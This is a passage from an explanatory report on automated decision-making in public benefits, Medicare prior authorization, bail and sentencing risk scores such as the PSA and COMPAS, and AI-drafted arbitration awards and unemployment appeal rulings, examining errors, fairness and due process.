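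The state argued that claimants had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the filing period began when the state took their money. In 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages for a violation of due process under the state constitution, and the state settled for $20 million a few months later.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, software mostly sorted cases. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards. From 2013 a self-learning model gave claims a risk score, and those with the highest scores went to officials for checking. The model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as one indicator, which the data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. The officials then applied a very harsh rule, under which a parent who had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill could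 have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

Australian recipients won their appeals, but the department continued as before. Dutch parents generally lost because the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the courts, the tax authority and the legislature, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. A more accurate risk model would have done little to help a parent who was correctly flagged for a missing signature.

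### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a pilot program that checks claims before the government pays them. It applies to traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, which had rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. Since January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington who want assurance that Medicare will pay have needed approval for 13 services, such as steroid injections in the spine. Six private companies, one per state, review the requests with the help of AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, says it chose services that may be fraudulent, wasteful or of low value, and cites an estimate that waste makes up a quarter of all health spending. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

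If the company approves a request, Medicare will generally pay the claim. If it refuses, the doctor can resubmit as often as he likes and discuss the case with another clinician, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CMS Launches WISeR Model to Curb Medicare Overuse* (2025). He can also bill Medicare anyway. Medicare will then deny the claim, and that denial can go through the usual appeals process, according to the Senate record on congress.wiki (2026). So a patient whose doctor won't risk working unpaid may never get a decision she can appeal. Doctors can also skip the request, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

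CMS says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay (statement reproduced in The Dispute Index, *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review*, 2026). Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that its AI can only approve. By these accounts, the software can approve payment alone but a refusal needs a human, which leaves open how much the software influences that human.

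The companies also have a financial interest in refusing. They earn a share of the money Medicare saves, as much as 20 percent according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. They lose the payment for a refusal that is reversed on appeal, but this is a weak deterrent if few people appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, most refusals go unchallenged even though most appeals succeed. Poor scores for timeliness and accuracy also reduce a company's pay, but only by 5 to 10 percent, according to the records.

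In September EFF published about 1,000 pages that CMS had released because of the lawsuit. The press has reported two figures from them, a wait of 83 days and a total of 5,944 denials. The 83-day wait is real but refers to one request, listed as unanswered for that long in a status report on page 234 of the main file. According to EFF's guide to the records, such reports came from the regional contractors that process Medicare's claims, so the figure did not originate with the pilot's critics.

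The number of denials is less certain. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, reports that records show two companies refused 5,944 requests in three months. EFF, citing a March 30 status report on page 322, says that two companies refused more than 20,000 in the program's first three months. The second count is more than three times the first, possibly because the counts cover different companies or treat resubmissions differently. Neither count shows how many refusals were wrong.

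Refusal rates also seem to vary a lot. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in those first months. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, 62 percent of requests were approved on first submission and 84 percent after review by physicians at the contractor, Cohere Health. The physicians apparently approved more than half of the requests that did not pass at first. This suggests that their review was more than a formality and that the first stage held up many requests that met the rules.

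CMS itself complained to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes the letters, which were part of a second release in October:

| Company | CMS's complaint | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaited a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility; said it had resolved most of the causes |
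| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to providers or patients | Blamed a compressed start; said clinical review was unaffected |
| Virtix Health (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials | None in the release |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal missed an extended deadline | None in the release |

About a month before launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It proposed to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. In March, one Ohio provider complained of waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number attached to a decision, even though automatic approval should have been quick. Other providers described patients crying in pain.

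The evidence of harm is strongest on delay. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval. According to Senator Cantwell's office, the hospitals also said that refusals often lacked a clear rationale and that Virtix let only the employee who had submitted a request see updates on it. In OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026), one physician says a claim was denied even though Virtix had approved his request. Hospitals lose money and staff time to these reviews, so they are not neutral, but CMS's own letters support some of their complaints.

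Virtix says its average turnaround fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by the eleventh week, though some requests could still have taken much longer. CMS required the company to submit a corrective plan for missing the 72-hour deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). CMS told Healthcare Dive that it had no evidence of inappropriate denials. In its Federal Register notice announcing the pilot (2025), CMS cited an earlier prior-authorization program for ambulance rides, which had not led to more deaths, hospital stays or emergency visits. That is decent evidence that prior authorization can be safe, but the earlier program covered a different service and provides little evidence about AI review.

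Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Independent clinicians could test whether anyone did by deciding a random sample of the refused requests again. Democrats in Congress have asked CMS for the numbers of approvals, refusals and appeals, and CMS told Healthcare Dive that it would answer them directly. A resolution to repeal the pilot failed in the Senate in July, 46 to 50. CMS's 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions.

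### The Veterans Affairs claims tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses automation at an earlier stage, to help staff review disability claims. Its software searches a veteran's file, which can run to thousands of pages, and pulls out evidence that seems relevant. The department has maintained that employees make the decisions. Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported in November that errors had increased sharply as the department relied more on automation. Employees said the tool's mistakes can delay benefits or cause the department to deny them.

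A tool like this can cause a wrong denial without recommending one. If it misses the one medical record that links a veteran's hearing loss to his service, the employee sees no evidence of the link and denies the claim, even though she applies the rules correctly. She would catch the mistake if she read the whole file, but the tool is meant to save her that work.

The employees' accounts are good evidence that the tool makes such mistakes, but weaker evidence that it caused the overall rise in errors. The department has also been deciding claims at record speed, about three million in fiscal year 2025, and staff make mistakes when they hurry, even without the software. Comparing similar claims processed with and without the tool would help separate its effect from the effect of speed.

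However, automation can shorten the wait for benefits. When the department first tried automation on high blood pressure claims, in 2021 and 2022, it said that some decisions took days instead of more than three months. A veteran with a valid claim could therefore receive income months sooner, though the faster decisions were not necessarily more accurate.

### Where automation has helped

The Social Security Administration uses a more cautious design for disability claims. Since the 2000s, it has used a statistical model to flag new applications that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence is easy to obtain. Examiners decide these first, usually aiming for about 20 days, while ordinary claims take months. The model cannot be used to deny a claim. A deserving applicant it does not flag waits in the normal queue, which harms her much less than a wrongful debt would.

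Better data can also fix the problem that averaging was meant to solve. Australian employers now send payroll figures to the tax office each time they pay staff, and Centrelink uses them to fill in people's income reports. The woman in the example would no longer need to prove when she earned her A$26,000. But accurate data can still produce bad decisions if the rule for using it is flawed. Britain's Universal Credit uses similar payroll feeds, and its software counted two months' wages in one month when a payday fell just before a weekend or holiday. Some working parents lost hundreds of pounds a year as a result. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government's refusal to fix this was irrational.

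### The faults these systems share

A caseworker who misunderstands a rule harms the people she deals with, and a colleague may correct her. If a department builds the same mistake into software, the mistake affects everyone with similar facts. US courts have seen this in disputes over software that cut disabled people's home care. Under the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test, a uniform mistake like averaging is a strong argument for more safeguards. WISeR is harder to judge on this point because little is public about how the companies' models work.

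The agencies also shifted the work of proof onto people badly placed to do it. Centrelink could have asked an employer for payroll records far more easily than a former kitchen hand could find five-year-old payslips. Doctors have always had to document why a Medicare patient needs treatment. WISeR moves that demand to before the procedure, when the patient suffers if the answer is slow, but it does not reverse the burden of proof as Centrelink did.

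Notices often failed to tell people what they had to disprove. Early Robodebt letters left out the phone number of the team handling the reviews and did not explain that the debt was calculated from averaged income. Dutch parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages of blacked-out text. A doctor who receives a blank WISeR decision letter has to guess which document to add before resubmitting.

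Finally, agencies collected alleged debts before reviewing them, if they reviewed them at all. Michigan seized tax refunds and garnished wages, and the Dutch tax authority deducted the debts from parents' other benefits. The reasoning in *Goldberg v. Kelly* about welfare recipients applies almost as well to someone who has left welfare for a low-paid job and then has her wages garnished. Most Robodebt victims waited years for refunds, and by then some had borrowed money or sold possessions to pay debts they never owed.

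## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

American criminal courts have mostly delegated less than the benefit agencies did. A program gives the judge a risk score, and the judge decides how to use it, both when deciding whether to require cash bail shortly after an arrest and when choosing a sentence after a conviction. Cash bail is a deposit the defendant must pay to wait for trial at home, and he normally gets it back if he returns to court. If he can't pay, he waits in jail without having been convicted. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail because he could not find $7,500.

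### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used tool for bail decisions, developed with money from the foundation Arnold Ventures. It adds up points for nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal record, and does not use race or gender. The totals convert into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which promotes the tool, lists every point value in its guide *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

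A 21-year-old man is arrested for shoplifting. He already has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. He has never served time.

| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
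| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | No flag |

Each jurisdiction turns the scores into a recommendation using a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of release. The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from California, places this man at Level 2. It gives him a 73 percent chance of appearing in court and a 55 percent chance of avoiding a new arrest. If he were 23, he would lose two points for age, his new-arrest score would fall to 4, and he would be at Level 1. That level usually means release with no extra conditions, while higher levels tend to bring more monitoring.

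The grid contains much of the policy because it determines how much risk a community will tolerate. The City of New Orleans raises a defendant's risk level by one if he has the violence flag, and recommends a detention hearing at the top level. Arizona Courts set maximum conditions for a flagged defendant, if the judge releases him at all. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves detention out of the grid because the law determines who is eligible for it. The guide also says that someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many places add special guidance for serious charges. The same group's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against coloring the high-score cells red or orange because those colors can alarm judges needlessly.

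### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from the company Northpointe, now called equivant. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

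Northpointe replied that a given score was about equally predictive for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own data, among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct but measured different things, and simple algebra shows why a tool can rarely satisfy both measures.

Suppose a tool flags some people in a group as high-risk. Four quantities describe how it does:

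- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- FPR (false positive rate) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags p(1−FNR)N of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

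FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50 and 25 percent. The tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in both groups.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
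| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 100/750 = 13% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group, yet a person who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged if he belongs to the first. To bring the first group's false positive rate down to 13 percent without changing the PPV, the tool would have to miss 80 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 40 percent. Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, the groups must differ in at least one of three measures: PPV, false positive rate or false negative rate (FNR). In Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's measure. Putting those base rates into the formula, with each group's own PPV and FNR, gives false positive rates of about 44 and 23 percent, almost exactly what ProPublica found.

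The same algebra applies to a judge who sorts people by intuition, so abolishing the score would not solve the problem. COMPAS could still be biased, because the base rates come from police and court records. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap in base rates reflects policing, and a tool that predicts those records equally well for both groups reproduces that part of the gap.

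Which measure should matter depends on what a court does with the score. A judge reading a file needs a high score to mean the same thing for everyone, which favors Northpointe's measure. But a false positive harms a person who would have stayed out of trouble, and the harm is much greater if a high score leads to jail than if it leads to a monthly phone call. A defendant can't contest his group's false positive rate at his own hearing, but that rate is a good reason for legislators to limit how much harm a high score can do.

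### What judges did with the scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who decide bail there saw the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The commissioners could demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

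*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the latest published analysis, covers 1,891 first arrests, around 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Counts in an earlier draft (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) show that commissioners disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases when they couldn't see it and 24.5 percent when they could. When they disagreed, they were usually more lenient. Without the PSA, they chose a signature bond in 195 cases where the recommendation was cash bail, and cash bail in 89 cases where it was a signature bond. About 25 percent of defendants got cash bail without the PSA and 26 percent with it, so the tool mostly changed which defendants got cash bail.

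It is hard to tell whether those changes were improvements, because nobody knows what a defendant who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment helps because both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If commissioners with the PSA give signature bonds to more of these people, they must be imposing unnecessary cash bail on correspondingly fewer.

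Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in commissioners' mistakes. Automatically following either the recommendation or Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same facts, would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The researchers estimate that the commissioners clearly did better than the PSA alone only if unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, it is unclear which did better.

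The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar result. The PSA moved commissioners' decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 55 percent got cash bail when commissioners saw the PSA and 42 percent when they did not. But new arrests were about equally common with the PSA (28 percent of cases) and without it (27 percent), and the PSA made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The researchers' best guess is that the PSA did not sort defendants well by risk in Dane County and that bail seldom changed behavior anyway. They estimated that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail.

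Judges in a second trial, in four Utah counties, leaned the other way. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases there. Judges demanded cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 percent of cases without the PSA and 46.1 percent with it. Whether that shift was an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to the harm of cash bail. Imai and colleagues also criticize risk scores in general for predicting only what a person will do if released, and not whether bail would change it. A defendant who forgets court dates could have the same score as one who leaves the state, though a text message reminder might be enough to bring the first to court.

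In Kentucky, judges' decisions changed when the recommendation attached to a risk score changed but the score did not. The tool the state used before the PSA gave defendants up to 24 points, and judges saw only whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Until then, judges had waived money bail in only 32 percent of those cases. The economist Alex Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, at 13 and 14 points. Lenient decisions rose by 50 percent just below the line, according to McKay, and did not change just above it.

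The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants, so better prediction can't explain the rise. Albright's explanation is that judges now risk less blame, because they can point to the legislature's recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. But Albright also reports in slides that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

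Fewer people got out of jail than these figures might suggest. Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. A summary by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent, whereas it would have risen by 37 points if judges had fully complied. The two Kentucky studies are compatible, since some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have found the money and been released anyway.

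Virginia has used risk scores at sentencing since the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders just above and just below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people with the recommendation. The study also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after Virginia introduced the scores. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

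Virginia's judges departed from the scores most clearly when sentencing young defendants. Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and full compliance would have raised it by 15 points. Racial gaps did not detectably change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Some of the judges' apparent errors therefore reflect a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing.

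### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A report prepared for his sentencing rated him high-risk on all three COMPAS scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using COMPAS violated due process because its secrecy kept him from testing its scientific validity and because it took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) rejected both arguments in *State v. Loomis*.

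Loomis could check and challenge the facts behind his COMPAS score, which came from his criminal record and his answers to a questionnaire. He could also argue that other evidence made the score a poor guide to his risk. But Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret, so he couldn't find out how much each answer counted or how the program turned the answers into a risk level.

The shoplifter in the PSA example can challenge an error more effectively than Loomis could. Suppose the missed court date on his record belongs to someone else. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires users to print his result for each factor on the report, so his lawyer can spot the mistake and recalculate. Both of his scores fall by one, and he moves from Level 2 to Level 1 on the Calaveras grid. Loomis could have corrected a similar mistake without knowing whether it mattered.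 Published weights are still hard to dispute, since a lawyer at a short bail hearing can hardly prove that a pending charge deserves two points instead of three.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge also has to explain the independent factors that support the sentence. And any sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

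- trade secrecy prevents disclosure of how the scores are calculated;
- the scores rely on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population;
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- its developers built it for corrections officials to use after sentencing.

These warnings give a judge good reasons to doubt a score but no way to act on that doubt. A judge who learns that scores may be too high for minority defendants still doesn't know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. The score's developer, equivant, presented the ruling as an endorsement in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, stressing that other factors had supported the score and that it had not been determinative. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

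### Use in 2025 and 2026

Courts kept using risk scores after the COMPAS dispute and the disappointing trials. As of June 2026, dozens of US jurisdictions gave judges the PSA, according to Imai and colleagues. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists states that use some form of risk assessment in sentencing, including Alabama, Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Nebraska and Oregon. Some of these uses are narrow. Colorado's entry, for example, covers only sex offenders.

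Political support for risk scores has weakened since Dane County began its trial. In 2020, California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with decisions based on risk assessment. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023 and let judges keep using validated risk assessment tools, but not as the sole basis for refusing release.

### Whether the judge's last word is enough

Defenders of risk scores point out that a judge still decides. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* states that the tool does not replace judicial discretion, and the trials support this. When shown the recommendation, commissioners in Dane County disagreed with it in about a quarter of cases, and judges in Utah disagreed in about half. In Virginia, discretion also protected young defendants from a rule that many people would find too harsh.

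But a score can still decide the outcome for some defendants. Among Dane County defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, showing the commissioner the PSA raised the share who got cash bail by 13 percentage points. The score probably made the difference for roughly one in eight of them. The researchers suspect that it sorted risk poorly in that county, and a commissioner's sign-off does not make it a better reason for requiring bail.

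*Loomis* has a similar weakness. If the independent factors would have produced the same sentence, the judge did not need the score. Otherwise, the defendant received a different sentence partly because of a calculation he couldn't examine. A judge can nearly always list other factors, and an appeal court will struggle to tell which ones mattered.

Scores also affect who answers for a decision. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends hurts them more than locking up someone who would not have. A recommendation to release can offset the pressure to lock people up, as it did in Kentucky. Elected legislators there had openly chosen leniency, and voters could hold them accountable for that choice. This argument for using scores is much weaker for COMPAS, whose weights come from a company that neither the defendant nor the voters can question.

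Giving a judge the final say adds most to legitimacy when the judge can learn something the score leaves out and must give reasons for following or rejecting it. A hearing makes both more likely. In the Utah trial, judges made the first bail decision online, using the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and whatever criminal history they looked up. Neither the defendant nor a lawyer could speak, so judges could overrule the score, but not because of anything the defendant told them.

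## Language models as arbitrators and drafters of rulings

A risk score gives a judge one figure to consider, whereas a large language model can draft the whole ruling. Two American organizations have built systems that draft rulings for a person to sign, one for private business disputes and the other for appeals over unemployment benefits in Nevada.

### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

Arbitration is private adjudication in which two parties agree, usually in a contract, to let a neutral person decide their dispute. Courts will enforce the ruling, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organization, has administered more than eight million disputes since 1926. In November 2025 it launched its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The AAA trained the tool on its own construction awards and refined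 it with examples labeled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The training set held more than 1,500 awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

Suppose a roofer says a developer owes him $40,000 for extra work. Their contract sends disputes to the AAA. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page set out what happens next:

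1. The roofer files his claim online and pays $2,500, which covers both the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
2. The developer has 10 business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the roofer's money and moves the case to ordinary arbitration.
3. The roofer files his arguments and evidence, the developer answers, and the roofer replies. Each has 10 business days per filing.
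4. The software summarizes the claims, evidence and legal authorities. Both sides check the summaries and comment on them.
5. The software picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If either side objects that this person is biased or unfit, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the software picks another.
6. The software lists the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the list. It then analyzes each issue, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award with brief reasons.
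7. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft and signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The fourth step is a useful safeguard. If the summary leaves out a text message in which the developer's site manager approved the extra work, the roofer can point this out before anyone decides the case. But the parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the software includes the message but wrongly concludes that a text can't change a written contract, the roofer will learn of the mistake only from the signed award.

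By then he can do little about it. He has 10 business days to ask for corrections, but the arbitrator may fix only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. Going to court is unlikely to help either. David Horton, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), says courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds such as bias or misconduct, and generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough. The human arbitrator is therefore almost the only check on the software's legal reasoning.

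### How much the human arbitrator decides

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) describes its AI Arbitrator's role in different ways. Its public page presents the AI as mainly an analytical and summarizing tool that makes no decisions. Under the rules, however, both parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision". In the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, Diana Didia, the association's chief information and innovation officer, distinguishes summarizing tools, which leave the judgment to the arbitrator, from the AI Arbitrator, which proposes outcomes for the arbitrator to validate. The rules and Didia's account are more informative than the public page, and they place the tool's role somewhere between drafting a ruling and deciding the case subject to sign-off.

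Didia defends this arrangement by arguing that human arbitrators get tired, rush and have biases, while software reads every line. That is an advantage in a construction case with hundreds of pages of invoices. But to notice when the software has misread something, the arbitrator would have to read those pages too, and a flat fee of $2,500, shared with the AAA, does not pay for many hours of reading.

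The software has also had faults that affected the human review. The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *Release Notes* for July 2026 list dozens of fixes. Before this update, an arbitrator could set the amounts in an award without completing the required review of the key issues, and the software could use an unfinished analysis of an issue. New cases also defaulted to a binding award, so a party could choose one without meaning to. After the update, the case page could still wrongly indicate that the claimant had not submitted a position statement, and the analysis of the issues still sometimes failed to appear. The AAA asked users who saw these faults to contact it so that it could make sure the arbitrator had everything.

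Bugs are common in new software, and the AAA deserves some credit for publishing these. Nothing in the notes indicates that any of them changed an award. But only the arbitrator sees the screen where an analysis might be missing, so a party such as a roofer can't report the problem.

### Savings, use and expansion

The AAA says the tool resolves cases 20 to 25 percent faster and costs 35 to 45 percent less. It has also said that case times can fall from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a cut of 40 to 50 percent, which is about twice as large. Under the rules, even 45 days is hard to reach if both sides use all their allotted time. The deadlines for the response, the three filings and the award add up to nine weeks (45 business days), before counting the time for feedback on the summaries. Cases can go faster if the parties file early, but then some of the time saved comes from the early filing rather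 than the AI.

It is also unclear which cases these figures come from. The AAA calls them early results, but *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says the tool had not produced its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. Simson (2026) reported that month in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* that many lawyers were excited about the tool but reluctant to be the first to use it. The AAA's page does not report the number of cases or how often arbitrators change a draft. Travers Smith, another law firm, suggests that parties would want to know whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. If arbitrators rarely change drafts, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might be careless. To find out which, the AAA would also need to have a second arbitrator decide some of the same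 cases without seeing the draft.

The AAA has expanded the tool anyway to cover commercial disputes as well as construction, though still only two-party cases decided on documents. As of July 2026 the tool accepted only claims for money and did not offer binding awards in California, where the state senate had voted in January to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated, non-binding decision based on its own submission. Quinn Emanuel reports that the simulator uses the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, and that the AAA hopes it will make parties more comfortable with the AI Arbitrator. A company that arbitrates often could also use the simulator to learn which arguments tend to succeed with the software.

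The AAA expects to move eventually into consumer and employment disputes, where consent would be a weaker safeguard. Two construction firms with lawyers can sensibly accept some risk of error for a cheap, quick award. A customer who clicks "I agree" on a company's standard terms has hardly made that choice, even if the contract records it.

Legal challenges have so far involved arbitrators who used AI on their own initiative. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing side accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute, but a federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. A Quebec court has annulled an award over the arbitrator's reliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious signs like invented citations. Parties to an AI Arbitrator case, however,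 know from the start that software will write the first draft.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In the systems covered so far, software influenced the first decision and an appeal was supposed to catch its mistakes. Nevada's project uses a language model in the appeal itself. In March 2026 the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation was preparing to introduce the tool, run by Google, within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The state had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million budget.

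Suppose the warehouse worker whose manager cut her shifts lives in Nevada. The agency has refused her claim because her employer says she quit, and she appeals. A referee, a state employee who works much like a judge, holds a hearing where the worker and her employer testify and present documents. Without the tool, the referee would then weigh the evidence and write a decision within 30 days. The tool takes in the hearing record and documents, checks Nevada's laws and regulations, and produces a ruling. Staff check the ruling, and it takes effect only if the referee signs it.

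Officials say the software can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person needs from ten minutes to several hours. But checking adds 10 to 30 minutes, so a case takes 15 to 35 minutes in total. That saves a lot of time on a complicated appeal but may save none on a simple one. It also creates an awkward incentive to check complicated appeals quickly, because they offer the largest savings only if staff check them about as fast as simple ones. Speed had also become less urgent, since the large pandemic backlog had subsided.

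The contract, which the state approved in August 2024, requires the software to make decisions that state workers judge correct 90 percent of the time. The agency wants a somewhat higher rate. Reaching an acceptable rate took longer than planned. In tests on old appeals, the software sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to draw on all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, said it had fixed both problems.

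A tool that just met the threshold would produce 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. If referees caught 80 of them, 20 workers or employers would still receive a wrong ruling. Whether that is worse than before depends on how often referees made mistakes without the tool. The 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how the test appeals came out. If referees had sided with the agency in 80 percent of them, a program that always sided with the agency would score 80 percent. A separate success rate for each outcome would show whether the tool was drafting rulings against claimants who should have won.

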